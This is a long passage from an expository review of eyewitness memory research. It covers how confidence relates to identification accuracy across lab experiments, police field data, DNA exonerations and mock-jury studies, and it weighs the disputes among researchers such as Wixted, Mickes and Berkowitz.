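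Finally, the witness must state her confidence immediately, before anyone can react to her choice. Mickes and colleagues agree with Wixted and Wells that this condition is essential, but regard it as different from the rest because it concerns which statement of confidence to use rather than how to run a lineup.

Mickes and colleagues are warier of the other four. If courts treat the list as a set of requirements, jurors may ignore a witness's confidence whenever the police broke a rule, even though her confidence would still be better evidence of her accuracy than the broken rule. Accuracy rose with confidence in the unfair lineups too, though it started and peaked lower. Mickes and colleagues also cite an experiment in which administrators steered witnesses towards the suspect. The witnesses were less confident than usual when the suspect was innocent but not when he was guilty, so their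 confidence still helped distinguish innocent suspects from guilty ones. Expert advice also changes. Six years earlier, researchers might have added a rule that witnesses should see the faces one at a time, a practice the US Justice Department has since suggested may make identifications less accurate.

This is a sound objection to disregarding confidence, but jurors also need to know how accurate a witness is likely to be when certain. In the black-eye experiment, witnesses who were certain after seeing an unfair lineup were right about as often as the least confident witnesses in the 15 pooled studies. A juror who assumed 97% accuracy would badly overestimate them, even though they were still more accurate than unsure witnesses who saw the same lineup.

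### Feedback after the identification

The detective who told Thompson she had done great was giving what psychologists call post-identification feedback. Wells and Bradfield published the best-known experiment on it in 1998. In such studies, a witness makes a mistaken identification and hears a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect." The researchers then ask how confident she was when she chose. The remark came after the choice, so it should not affect her answer.

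Wixted and Wells describe a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, in which Steblay, Wells and Douglass found that such remarks raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. If confidence follows a bell curve, an average mistaken witness who heard such a remark would be more confident than about 84% of those who heard nothing. Feedback also made witnesses remember having had a better view of the culprit and having paid closer attention. A juror who tries to check a witness's confidence by asking how good her view was may therefore get another inflated answer.

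Witnesses can't correct for the effect because they don't notice it. When Wells and Bradfield asked whether the feedback had influenced them, most said no, but those who said no had been influenced as much as those who said yes.

Feedback raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of witnesses who chose correctly, so it makes witnesses overconfident and also makes their confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy. If it raised everyone's confidence by the same amount, more confident witnesses would still be more accurate than less confident ones.

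A witness can become more confident before trial even if nobody tells her she chose correctly. In a 2012 experiment, telling mistaken witnesses that they had been really great witnesses made them more confident. The praise had no such effect on witnesses who knew that the administrator could not tell the suspect from the fillers, presumably because it couldn't indicate whether they had picked the suspect. Learning that another witness picked the same person also inflates confidence. So does expecting cross-examination and preparing for it, probably because rehearsal makes a memory more vivid whether or not it is true.

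### Seeing the suspect a second time

Thompson may have picked Cotton from the live lineup because she remembered his photograph. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) discusses two further risks of showing a witness the same suspect twice. The witness may infer from his reappearance that he is the man the police want. She may also wish to stay consistent with her first choice, which psychologists call the commitment effect. In one experiment the paper describes, 88% of the people who identified a suspect shown alone picked him again from a later lineup, whether or not he was guilty.

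An earlier lineup can also protect a guilty person. Hinz and Pezdek showed witnesses a lineup without the culprit and later a second one that included him. In the second lineup, 76% of witnesses identified the culprit when the other faces were all new, but only 42% did when one of the innocent faces had also been in the first lineup.

A second viewing could make confidence less informative by making an innocent face feel familiar. If witnesses don't require a stronger feeling of familiarity than before to call themselves certain, they will identify more innocent people with certainty. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether confidence rises at a second viewing without any feedback. Godfrey and Clark found that people who chose the same suspect twice were more confident the second time, but Steblay, Tix and Benson did not.

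Lin and colleagues tried to remove the bias by showing the whole lineup again, including the fillers. In two online experiments, 591 and 883 people completed both lineups, which were one, three or five days apart. Familiarity and commitment still affected their choices, but highly confident witnesses were highly accurate in both lineups. Repetition seems to do the most harm when only the suspect appears again. A second lineup still can't replace a record of the first, because the participants in these experiments heard nothing from police officers between lineups.

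### Showups

Police often skip the lineup and hold a showup, in which they show the witness only one person, someone they have stopped near the scene. There are no fillers for the witness to pick by mistake, so every mistaken identification is of the suspect. In earlier experiments, highly confident witnesses were less accurate when shown a single photograph than when shown a photo lineup.

In *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups*, Amendola, Mickes and colleagues (2025) tested showups with live people instead. Each of 229 visitors to a neuroscience festival in Bristol looked at an actor from 12 feet away for about ten seconds. After a five-minute distraction, the visitor saw either the same actor in different clothes or another actor of the same sex and race, and said whether this was the person they had seen earlier.

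| Stated confidence | Right identifications | Wrong identifications | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely" | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| "Probably" or a guess | 29 | 7 | 81% |

Faster identifications were also more accurate. The perfect accuracy of "definitely" identifications is based on only 109 showups with an innocent person. Even if witnesses "definitely" identified the innocent person in almost 3% of such showups, a sample of that size would still contain no such errors about one time in twenty. At that error rate, "definitely" identifications would be about 96% accurate when half the suspects are guilty.

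The conditions in Bristol also made identification easier. The witnesses were calm, had been told to remember the actor, and waited only minutes. Amendola and colleagues contrast their result with a 2017 experiment by Eisen and colleagues, in which the suspect stood beside two uniformed officers with his hands behind his back, as if in handcuffs. Accuracy in that experiment fell as confidence rose. The officers and apparent handcuffs gave witnesses a reason for confidence unrelated to memory. The Bristol result therefore supports trusting a confident identification from a neutral showup, but it provides little evidence about showups in which the suspect appears to be in custody.

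### Poor views and faces of another race

The experiments mostly suggest that a witness's certainty is as good a sign of accuracy after a brief glimpse or a long delay as under better conditions, though jurors may reasonably suspect otherwise. In a study by Palmer and colleagues, people who saw the culprit for 5 seconds made more mistakes than those who saw him for 90, and people tested after a week made more than those tested immediately, but highly confident witnesses were equally accurate in each case. Wixted and Wells report similar results for crimes with and without a visible weapon, and for delays of up to nine months. Witnesses thus seem to adjust their criteria for high confidence to the conditions, as signal detection theory allows.

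High confidence does not always mean high accuracy. In one test of recognition at different distances, highly confident answers were never more than 90% accurate, and they were only about 70% accurate at the longest distances. Each person in that test judged 16 individual faces rather than lineups, so the results may exaggerate the problem for a real witness.

The race of the culprit may be another exception. People tend to recognise faces of their own race better than others, and Thompson was White while Cotton was Black. *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?* (Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment with 202 White and 203 Asian participants. Each watched four videos, about 30 seconds long, of a White or an East Asian man stealing money from a purse. After answering questions about a crowded picture for half a minute, participants looked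 through a six-person lineup twice, one face at a time.

White participants recognised White culprits better than Asian ones, and their confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy with White faces. When they were more than 90% confident, their suspect identifications were an estimated 95 to 99% accurate with White faces but 82 to 93% accurate with Asian faces. At 51 to 70% confidence, the ranges were 80 to 89% and 55 to 68%. Asian participants showed no clear difference in accuracy between White and Asian faces, perhaps because most of them lived in the United States and saw White faces every day.

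The evidence that race caused this difference is thin. Töredi and colleagues discarded one Asian culprit's results because his lineup proved biased, so they could compare only one Asian face with two White ones. The remaining Asian culprit's lineup was probably less fair than those for the White culprits. They used mistaken witnesses' choices to calculate how many of the six faces in each lineup were plausible, and got about 3.5 and 4.1 for the two White lineups but no more than 2.4 for either Asian one. They adjusted their accuracy figures for this, but the adjustment divides errors evenly among the plausible faces, so it can't show whether witnesses would have chosen a real innocent suspect more often than the others.

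Their overall measures of calibration also showed no significant difference by race. An earlier study of White and Black faces by Dodson and Dobolyi had found that highly confident witnesses were about equally accurate with both. An experiment using many culprits of each race and equally fair lineups could test whether a witness's confidence is a weaker sign of accuracy when the face is of another race.

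## Police records and wrongful convictions: confidence in real cases

Researchers who study real cases can see whom a witness picked and how sure she was, but they seldom know whether the suspect was guilty. A researcher who treated convictions as proof of guilt would have counted Thompson's mistaken identification of Cotton as correct, since two juries convicted him largely because they believed her. DNA is better evidence, but Amendola and colleagues point out that it is available in only a fraction of cases, mainly murders and sexual assaults by strangers, and that it may place someone at the scene without showing that he committed the crime.

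Researchers therefore rely on the fact that lineup fillers are innocent, on their judgment of how much other evidence there is against a suspect, and on the few hundred cases in which DNA later cleared the person convicted.

### Robbery lineups in Houston

In *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016) used the fillers in 348 photo lineups to estimate how reliable the witnesses' identifications were. Robbery detectives in Houston, Texas, held the lineups in 2013. Each lineup had five fillers and one suspect, who was a stranger to the witness. The officer showing the photographs did not know who the suspect was. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

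Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times, and nobody 130 times. Nearly half of the picks were therefore certainly wrong, but witnesses made most of these mistakes hesitantly. The counts below come from Wixted and Mickes (2025), *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, and the last column gives the 2016 estimates.

| Stated confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Share of picks that fell on the suspect | Estimated suspect-identification accuracy |
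|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 22% | 64% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 46% | 87% |
| High | 71 | 17 | 81% | 97% |

Amendola and colleagues describe the suspect's share as rising from less than 20% to over 70%, slightly below what these counts give. Guessing would give 17%, so the low-confidence witnesses did barely better than chance.

The last column requires a model, because some of the suspects witnesses picked were presumably innocent. In the simpler of the two models that Wixted and colleagues used, a witness either recognises the culprit or guesses. In a fair lineup, witnesses who guess pick the suspect about once for every five times they pick a filler. Witnesses confidently picked fillers 17 times, so about 3.4 of the confident picks of suspects would also be guesses. If half the lineups contained the culprit, some of those guesses would have chosen him by luck. The model estimates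 that about 2 of the 71 suspects were innocent, which gives the figure of 97%.

The result for confident witnesses doesn't depend much on how many suspects were guilty. Even if all 17 confident filler picks came from lineups without the culprit, only about 3.4 of the 71 suspects picked with confidence would be innocent, and accuracy would still be 95%. In the same worst case, about 11 of the 15 suspects picked by low-confidence witnesses would be innocent. These figures are averages, and with so few cases, chance could shift them by several percentage points.

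The other model, which uses signal detection theory, gave similar results for confident witnesses. It also produced the estimate that only 35% of the Houston lineups contained a guilty suspect, although nobody knows who was guilty in those cases. Wixted and Mickes checked the method on a laboratory experiment with 6,230 participants by Ayala, Smith and Wells. They mixed the lineups so that 35% contained the culprit, then ran the model without data on which ones did. Its estimates were 32% for lineups that showed all the faces together and 37% for those that showed them one at a time. Highly confident suspect identifications in that experiment were also about 97% accurate.

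Both models assume that the lineups were fair. If half of all mistaken picks, rather than a sixth, landed on the innocent suspect, as many as 17 of the 71 confidently identified suspects could be innocent, and accuracy could be as low as 76%. Wixted and colleagues checked 30 of the lineups by asking 49 people to pick out the suspect from the witnesses' descriptions alone. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

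A second group of Houston lineups did worse on the test. In these, the detective on the case showed the photographs but could not see which one the witness was looking at. In the supplement to *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identifications from Police Lineups*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues report that people working from the descriptions picked the suspect 28% of the time. They suggest that detectives build a lineup more carefully when a colleague will see it. The 97% figure comes from the fairer group of lineups.

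Critics have also argued that a lineup can pass this test and still be biased. An innocent man may be a suspect, as McAlister was, because he resembles a picture of the culprit, while the fillers merely fit the description. The model would then underestimate the errors, since Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, found that such estimates are valid only for unbiased lineups. In 2025 Wixted and Mickes refitted the model, allowing innocent suspects to match witnesses' memories better than fillers did. The best fit showed no such bias, which is reassuring, but 348 lineups are probably too few to rule out a modest one.

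The detectives' records of other evidence of guilt provide a separate check. Detectives reported such evidence against 85% of the suspects whom witnesses identified, but in only 52% of cases where the witness picked nobody. It was also more common when the witness was more confident, although that trend fell just short of statistical significance. Detectives reported the evidence and the witness's confidence on the same questionnaire, so a confident identification may have made the rest of the case look stronger to them.

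Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi used the Houston records in 2021 to test whether a poor view of the robber makes confident witnesses less accurate. Confident witnesses picked the suspect rather than a filler 87% of the time after a good view and 71% after a poor one, and the researchers concluded that a poor view reduces accuracy even among confident witnesses. Wixted and Mickes reply that most of the extra mistakes are identifications of fillers. When they combined viewing distances in the Ayala experiment to produce nearly the same two percentages, suspect-identification accuracy was 98% for the better view and 96% for the worse one. So a poor view leads confident witnesses to make more mistakes, but it seems to put few additional innocent suspects at risk. The risk was greater at the longest distance, 210 feet, where suspect-identification accuracy was 89%, though fewer than 3% of participants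 at that distance confidently identified a suspect.

### Showups in Denver and Hartford

Showups have no fillers to reveal mistakes, so researchers need some other sign of guilt. In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) followed their Bristol experiment with a study of 153 police showups, 73 in Denver, Colorado, and 80 in Hartford, Connecticut. Both police forces told witnesses that the person might not be the culprit and asked them to say in their own words how certain they were. The researchers sorted these statements into four levels of certainty.

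The researchers used the strength of the other evidence to estimate whether each suspect was guilty. Two former criminal justice officials rated each case from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong) on a scale that covered factors such as physical evidence, the suspect's statements and the suspect's history. The researchers treated suspects rated 4 or more as probably guilty and those rated 2 or less as probably innocent. They left out the 11 cases in between.

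| What the witness said | Strong other evidence | Weak other evidence | Share with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the person | 4 | 13 | 24% |
| Possibly the person | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Probably the person | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| Definitely the person | 72 | 7 | 91% |

Confidence and evidence strength had a correlation of .56, which is high for this field, though that figure includes witnesses who rejected the suspect. Among witnesses who made an identification, support for a link between confidence and evidence strength comes mainly from the ten who said "possibly". "Definitely" was no better than "probably", and chance could explain the small difference between them. The evidence was strong against 81% of all suspects, so a confident witness usually identified someone who already had strong evidence against him.

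Strong evidence is also an imperfect sign of guilt. In an earlier study in Austin, Texas, cases that ended in a conviction averaged 4.34 on the scale and cases that prosecutors dropped averaged 2.5, so the ratings predict what prosecutors and courts do, but both make mistakes. The witness's confidence may also lead police to some of the evidence. Officers have good reason to arrest and search a man whom the witness "definitely" recognises. If the witness only "possibly" recognises a guilty man, officers may let him go without finding the stolen phone in his pocket, and his case would then count as one of probable innocence.

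Amendola and colleagues say they removed the witness's decision and the case outcome from the files, but the 2026 article lists case outcomes among the material the raters received. If the raters did see the outcomes, a conviction could have influenced their ratings.

The researchers had hoped for about 350 showups, but many files had no usable statement of confidence. Amendola and colleagues give the example of a witness who, when asked how confident she is, answers "that was the hat he was wearing."

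### What the DNA exonerations record

DNA exonerations avoid the problem of unknown guilt, because everyone in them is innocent. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 in the United States. Mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to 190 of the convictions, and he obtained trial records for 161 of those. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, list the early warning signs that those records contain:

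| Warning sign in the trial record | Cases |
|---|---|
| The witness had at some point picked a filler, another suspect or nobody | 64 |
| The witness testified to having been unsure at first | 34 |
| The witness said they never saw the culprit's face | 15 |
| At least one of these | 91 |

The total, sometimes given as 92, is at the centre of a dispute. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, in *In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory was Not the Problem*, describe the 91 as every case in which anyone could determine the witness's initial confidence. They write that in all of them the witness expressed low confidence, if she identified the suspect at all. This makes it sound as though Garrett found 91 records of initial confidence, all of them low.

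The 91 cases are those in which some problem with the identification came out at trial. They exclude cases with no sign of doubt or difficulty, which is where confident mistakes at the first identification would be found. The count therefore can't show that such mistakes are rare.

For the other 70 cases, nobody knows how confident the witness was at first, because lawyers did not always ask and police in the 1980s and 1990s did not usually write it down. Only four of the 161 cases had a recording of the whole identification procedure. Some of the 70 witnesses may have hesitated as Thompson did and forgotten it by the trial, while others may have been sure immediately. If the testimony is right, between 57% and 100% of the 161 cases had an early warning sign.

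Even if all 70 witnesses had been certain at the first lineup, this would not contradict the Houston result. At 97% accuracy, three of every 100 confidently identified suspects are still innocent, and exonerations include only errors. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how many confident identifications were right. Berkowitz and colleagues note that no database even records how many trials rely on eyewitnesses.

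Amendola and colleagues roughly estimate the rate of wrongful convictions of all kinds. They divide known exonerations for violent crimes by an estimate of all convictions for such crimes, and get about one in 3,166. But this counts only discovered errors. They also cite research based on prisoner surveys that put the rate as high as 6%.

### Whether courts should trust a confident first identification

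Berkowitz and colleagues think researchers have overstated to the courts how reliable a witness's initial confidence is. Their strongest argument is that a witness's memory may go wrong before the police hold a lineup. They imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack. The clerk becomes convinced that this man is the attacker, takes the newspaper to the police, and then confidently picks him from a lineup. Even if the lineup is fair, the clerk's confidence could come from the newspaper photograph.

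Witnesses may often have pointed someone out before the lineup. By July 2019, the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database, had recorded 703 exonerations involving mistaken eyewitnesses. In 321 of them, an eyewitness had first made the innocent person a suspect, perhaps by giving a description or by thinking she saw her attacker in the street. If a witness has already pointed someone out informally, her confidence at the lineup is not really her initial confidence. Wade, Nash and Lindsay (2018), in *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, raise the same worry about what witnesses encounter before their first police interview.

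Witnesses also differ in ways a jury can't see. In research that Berkowitz and colleagues cite, people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tended to be overconfident when they were wrong.

Their example of overselling is Wixted's testimony at a New York criminal trial in 2019. Wixted told the jury that a witness's confidence at the first test was the most important factor "because that's the indicator of whether it's reliable or not." Wixted also described the 91 exonerations as cases with a record of the first test, and said that in every one the witness had made clear that they were not confident. A juror could easily have concluded that researchers had looked for confident mistakes at the first test among the exonerations and found none.

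Wixted, Mickes and Fisher's best argument comes from the same exonerations. The police procedures were often terrible, and some witnesses' memories may already have been contaminated. Yet many of those witnesses at first hesitated, picked someone else or picked nobody. As in Cotton's case, heeding that first response could have protected an innocent person. "Ignoring low confidence in the beginning is a grave error," Wixted said in Medical Xpress' *Confidence counts* (2015). This argument doesn't depend on what happened in the other 70 cases.

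They add that critics have offered no direct evidence that confident first identifications are unreliable in real cases, and that few such identifications are known to have led to a wrongful conviction. The second point is weak, because police so seldom recorded how confident witnesses were at the first identification that such cases would be hard to find even if there were many.

Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2022) replied to Berkowitz and colleagues in the journal *Memory*. They denied having claimed that "confidence trumps all", and said jurors in the exoneration cases had made that mistake by trusting a witness's certainty in court. Garrett, Berkowitz and Loftus (2022) responded with *Eyewitness Confidence May Not Be Ready for the Courts*. A jury might not notice the difference between calling confidence the most important factor and saying that nothing else matters. Wixted and Mickes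 (2025) say that courts should also consider how quickly the witness decided and what words she used. They acknowledge that most real cases do not meet pristine conditions.

Researchers still disagree about how much a confident first identification should count when nobody can establish what the witness saw or heard beforehand. The Houston study supports considerable trust in a confident identification when the witness's memory is uncontaminated and is first tested with a fair lineup, run by an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is. There is no comparable field evidence for witnesses who had already seen the suspect's photograph online or in a newspaper.

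Both sides agree that low confidence at the first identification, or a failure to pick the suspect, is a warning sign. They also agree that confidence in court is a poor guide to accuracy. Nearly all the eyewitnesses in the exoneration trials were highly confident when they identified the defendant in court, and Wixted and colleagues explicitly exclude courtroom identifications from their conclusions about Houston.

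## Mock-jury experiments: how much weight jurors give confidence

To find out how much a witness's confidence in court sways a jury, psychologists show mock jurors versions of the same trial that differ in how confident the witness is, then compare the verdicts.

### The ten-factor robbery trial

*Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes an influential experiment in which 450 people watched a videotaped robbery trial. Most were students, but 129 were experienced jurors from Dane County, Wisconsin. The main evidence was one woman's identification of the defendant. The testimony varied in ten ways, one of which was her confidence. Three others concerned the crime: whether the robber was disguised, showed a weapon or behaved violently. The remaining six were the delay before the lineup, whether the witness had looked at mugshots, the officer's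 instructions, the number of people in the lineup, how closely they resembled the robber, and whether she heard them speak.

When the witness said she was 100% confident, 51% of the mock jurors convicted, compared with 37% when she said she was 80% confident. On average, they put the chance that she was right at 67% in the first case and 60% in the second.

Nothing else made a substantial difference across the whole group. The experienced jurors, however, thought the identification was more likely to be right when the weapon was visible, although earlier research had found that a visible weapon makes witnesses less accurate.

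Inattention can't explain this, because participants remembered the viewing conditions with over 90% accuracy and the lawyers had stressed those conditions in their closing arguments. Penrod and Cutler also considered whether jurors assumed the witness had already allowed for a bad view, so they asked participants how likely an average person would be to make a correct identification in the same circumstances. The answers no longer depended on the witness's confidence, but they didn't depend on the circumstances either.

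Penrod and Cutler concluded that jurors give confidence disproportionate weight. They relied on an average correlation of .25 between confidence and accuracy, a kind of figure that later researchers found misleading. Drawing on Wixted and Wells, Helm and Chen (2025) write in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* that witnesses who are 70 to 80% confident are right about 90% of the time, and those who are 90 to 100% confident are right more than 95% of the time. By these rough benchmarks, a seven-point rise in belief is reasonable.

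But the benchmarks apply to confidence at a fair first lineup, and this witness stated hers in court. Half the participants also heard the officer testify that he had filled the lineup with anyone who was available, and this hardly affected their verdicts. It may have had a small effect, since a comparison between two groups of about 225 people could easily miss a difference of five percentage points. Still, an unfair lineup should have made them trust her certainty much less.

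### Certainty at trial and doubt at the lineup

Garrett, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*, tested whether jurors who hear about a witness's confidence at the police lineup give it more weight than her confidence in court. They showed videos of eyewitness testimony to 1,684 people, chosen to match the American population in age, race, gender and region. The videos varied in seven respects, including the witness's confidence at the lineup and in court. They used a fractional factorial design, which separates the effects of several factors by testing a selected subset of the possible combinations.

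Mock jurors gave the most weight to the witness's confidence in court, regardless of whether the witness said they had been sure or unsure at the lineup. The type of crime, the race of the witness and defendant, the judge's instructions and expert testimony had no detectable influence. Telling Cotton's first jury about Thompson's early hesitation might therefore not have been enough to offset her confidence in court.

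Even so, a confident witness doesn't guarantee a conviction. Helm and Chen, citing a 2022 review by Slane and Dodson, describe the effect of confidence as apparently modest. This is compatible with the results above, because confidence can matter more than anything else the researchers varied and still leave many jurors unconvinced. In the robbery trial, almost half voted to acquit even though the witness claimed to be 100% sure.

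Jurors also give early doubt more weight when they can see it. In *Confidence Inflation in Eyewitnesses*, Douglass and Jones (2013) showed 131 people a videotaped trial with a witness who was confident in court. She had been either equally confident at the identification or much less so. Some participants saw a recording of the identification, which included her first statement of confidence, while others watched her read that statement aloud at the trial. The inflation in her confidence had a stronger effect on participants' judgments of her and of the defendant's guilt when they saw the recording. A witness who reads out her old doubts after becoming certain may make them sound unimportant.

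### Feedback makes mistaken witnesses believable

A scripted witness hasn't identified anyone, so scripted trials can't show whether jurors can tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Smalarz and Wells (2014), in *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators' abilities to discriminate*, filmed people testifying about identifications they had actually made after watching a simulated crime. Some had picked the culprit and others an innocent person. The researchers had told some witnesses in each group, "Good job! You got the guy." A new set of participants then watched the testimony and judged whether each witness was right.

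The percentages in the first two columns below are from Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*. The last column follows from them if half the witnesses are accurate.

| What the witness heard | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | Believed witnesses who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 36% | 66% |
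| Confirming feedback | About 63% | About 63% | 50% |

When witnesses had received no feedback, the viewers could distinguish accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, though not very well. They did no better than chance when the witnesses had received feedback. This fits the finding that feedback raises confidence more in mistaken witnesses than in accurate ones.

Keeping statements of confidence out of the testimony would not solve the problem. In *Does post-identification feedback affect evaluations of eyewitness testimony and identification procedures?*, Douglass, Neuschatz and colleagues (2010) found that 156 viewers judged witnesses who had received confirming feedback to be more accurate, whether or not the testimony included a statement of confidence. The witnesses' inflated accounts of their view and attention may have been enough to persuade the viewers. In a second experiment, 161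 people watched the identification itself, including the feedback. They too favoured witnesses who had been told they were right, even after being instructed to disregard the feedback.

### When a confident witness makes a mistake

Confidence can also count against a witness. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments comparing confident and unsure witnesses who turned out to be wrong about something, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the experiments for the British Psychological Society in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*.

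In the first experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a theft on a university campus. The main prosecution witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions he made an error, saying that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when neither made the error, but less credible when both did. They were as likely to convict when an unsure witness made the error as when a certain witness did not. With only about 12 students per version, these comparisons are imprecise.

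In the second, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses. They found the more confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had misremembered what they did earlier that day. The confident witness then lost more credibility, but reports differ on how much more. Jarrett reports that the less confident witness became the more credible of the two. *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* (Lebensfeld, 2022) describes them as similarly credible after the error.

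The less confident witness in that experiment was sure about the accident and unsure only about the detail that proved wrong. Readers might therefore have rewarded modesty, or they might have noticed that the witness knew which memory was weak. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney tested these two explanations in 2008 by adding a witness who was wrong about a detail he had been sure of and right about one he had doubted. They concluded that whom people believed depended on whether the witness's confidence matched his accuracy, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained it.

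They also tested an excusable error. A confident witness named the wrong passenger in a car, and participants then learned that the passenger had an identical twin who had probably been there instead. The witness's credibility recovered. Participants apparently judged the witness by whether he had good grounds for being sure, which is a better test than whether he turned out to be right.

One confident mistake should lower jurors' trust in a witness's other confident statements. Suppose half of all witnesses are careful and get 5% of their "certain" statements wrong, while the other half are careless and get 30% wrong. Before any error comes to light, a certain statement has an 82.5% chance of being right. After one certain statement proves false, the odds are six to one that the witness is careless, and the chance that the next one is right falls to about 74%. A false statement is much weaker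 evidence of carelessness if the witness had admitted it might be wrong.

The calculation assumes that people who are careless about times are also careless about faces, which may not be true. Helm and Chen cite research suggesting that an inconsistency reveals little about the accuracy of the rest of a witness's testimony. A lawyer who exposes a confident mistake about the time of day may therefore make jurors doubt an accurate identification more than the mistake justifies.

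Jurors don't react to every mistake. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017), in *Judging guilt and accuracy*, cite an experiment by Brewer and Burke in which a highly confident witness said that a robber had threatened to shoot him, and later said that the robber had made no threat. The contradiction did not affect judgments of guilt. Helm and Chen, however, list several experiments in which even minor inconsistencies made witnesses less believable. The results may differ because a contradiction requires jurors to remember both statements and work out that one must be false. Tenney and colleagues, by contrast, told their second group of participants that the witnesses were wrong.

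### Poor views and reasons that jurors can check

Jurors may also doubt a confident witness who saw the crime under poor conditions. In three studies that Lebensfeld describes, people read short accounts of crimes in which the witness was far away or drunk, the light was bad, or the culprit wore a disguise. These facts reduced belief in highly confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones.

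Lebensfeld then tested 752 people with a transcript about a stolen purse. The witness either saw the thief's face clearly or saw it poorly because she was about 40 feet away, the street was dim or the thief wore a medical mask. Participants rated the accuracy of her identification from 0 to 10. After a good view, they gave the highly confident witness 6.48 and the moderately confident one 5.72. After a poor view, the ratings were 4.20 and 4.01, which were not significantly different. Confidence thus raised ratings more after a good view than after a poor one, but this difference was barely significant, and it lost significance when Lebensfeld included participants who had rushed through the study.

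How well the witness saw the face changed the ratings about four times as much as her confidence did, whereas a disguise had made almost no difference in the ten-factor robbery trial. Participants took about three minutes on average to read the short purse transcript and answer the first questions. In the poor-view versions, the witness said outright that she had not seen the face well. Participants in the robbery trial had to judge for themselves how a disguise would affect a witness's memory, while two lawyers argued over a good deal of other evidence.

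Lebensfeld suspected that people saw a confident witness with a poor view as overconfident. To test this, Lebensfeld had participants learn that the witness had been right about the minor details she was sure of and wrong only about one she had doubted. This should have shown that her confidence was well calibrated, but it did not protect her from the effect of a poor view. Participants still considered the highly confident witness overconfident, and more so after a good view than after a poor one. The cause of the effect therefore remains unclear.

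Researchers also disagree about whether jurors are right to react this way. Wixted and Mickes argue that a poor view hardly reduces the accuracy of highly confident suspect identifications. But *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* varied how long children and adults saw the culprit and found that high confidence did not predict accuracy in either group. The purse-theft witness was also testifying a month after the crime when a lawyer asked how sure she was of the defendant. A juror who didn't know how confident she had been at the lineup had good reason to discount her answer, however well she had seen the thief.

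A witness can also lose trust by explaining her confidence. Dodson and Dobolyi showed 300 White American adults eight fair lineups, with the witness's choice marked, and told them how sure the witness was. A third of the participants read nothing more, a third also read a reason nobody else could check, such as "I would never forget him", and a third also read a reason that named a facial feature, such as "I remember his chin." They rated the suspect's likely guilt from 50% (equally likely to be guilty or innocent) to 100% (certainly guilty).

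| Reason given | Guilt rating, highly confident witness | Guilt rating, moderately confident witness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 64.6% |
| One that nobody else can check | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| A facial feature | 68.7% | 61.8% |

The highly confident witness scored about 10 points lower when naming a feature than when giving no reason, and nearly 13 points lower than when giving a reason that nobody could check. Naming a feature made little difference to the moderately confident witness's score. The pattern held for all eight features the researchers used.

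They attribute the effect to what participants could see. A participant who read that the witness remembered a man's chin could look at the chin and see that it was ordinary, as it usually is in a fair lineup. The effect persisted in a second experiment when the witness gave her confidence as a number, so participants were not simply misjudging how sure she meant to be. It was strongest when participants could see the whole lineup, moderate when they saw one face and minimal when they saw none. Lebensfeld cites later research in which the effect shrank greatly when the feature was distinctive.

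This doubt may be misplaced, since Dodson and Dobolyi cite evidence that people recognise faces more accurately when they remember a specific feature than when a face just seems familiar. About 30% of witnesses in a study of 183 real American cases mentioned a feature, so the doubt could harm many honest witnesses. A strategic speaker could avoid it by giving only reasons that listeners can't check.

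### What jurors need to learn

All these corrections depended on information the researchers supplied. Participants learned that the witness was wrong about the time, had stood across the street, or was relying on an ordinary chin. A real juror learns such things only if someone discovers them and presents them in court. Otherwise, as MacCoun and colleagues argue, people assume a confident speaker is likely to be right.

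Lebensfeld describes research in which people learned that a witness had picked a known innocent person before identifying the defendant. They trusted her later identification less if she had been highly confident in the earlier mistake than if she had been unsure. A defendant can benefit from this reaction only if the police recorded both the mistaken choice and the witness's confidence in it.

Learning the damaging fact may not be enough. Lebensfeld and Smalarz filmed 128 student witnesses, half of them accurate and half mistaken, and gave confirming feedback to some in each group. An interviewer then cross-examined the witnesses. All those who had received feedback admitted it, and most said it might have influenced at least some of their answers. The interviewer also told these witnesses that research had shown feedback to have this effect.

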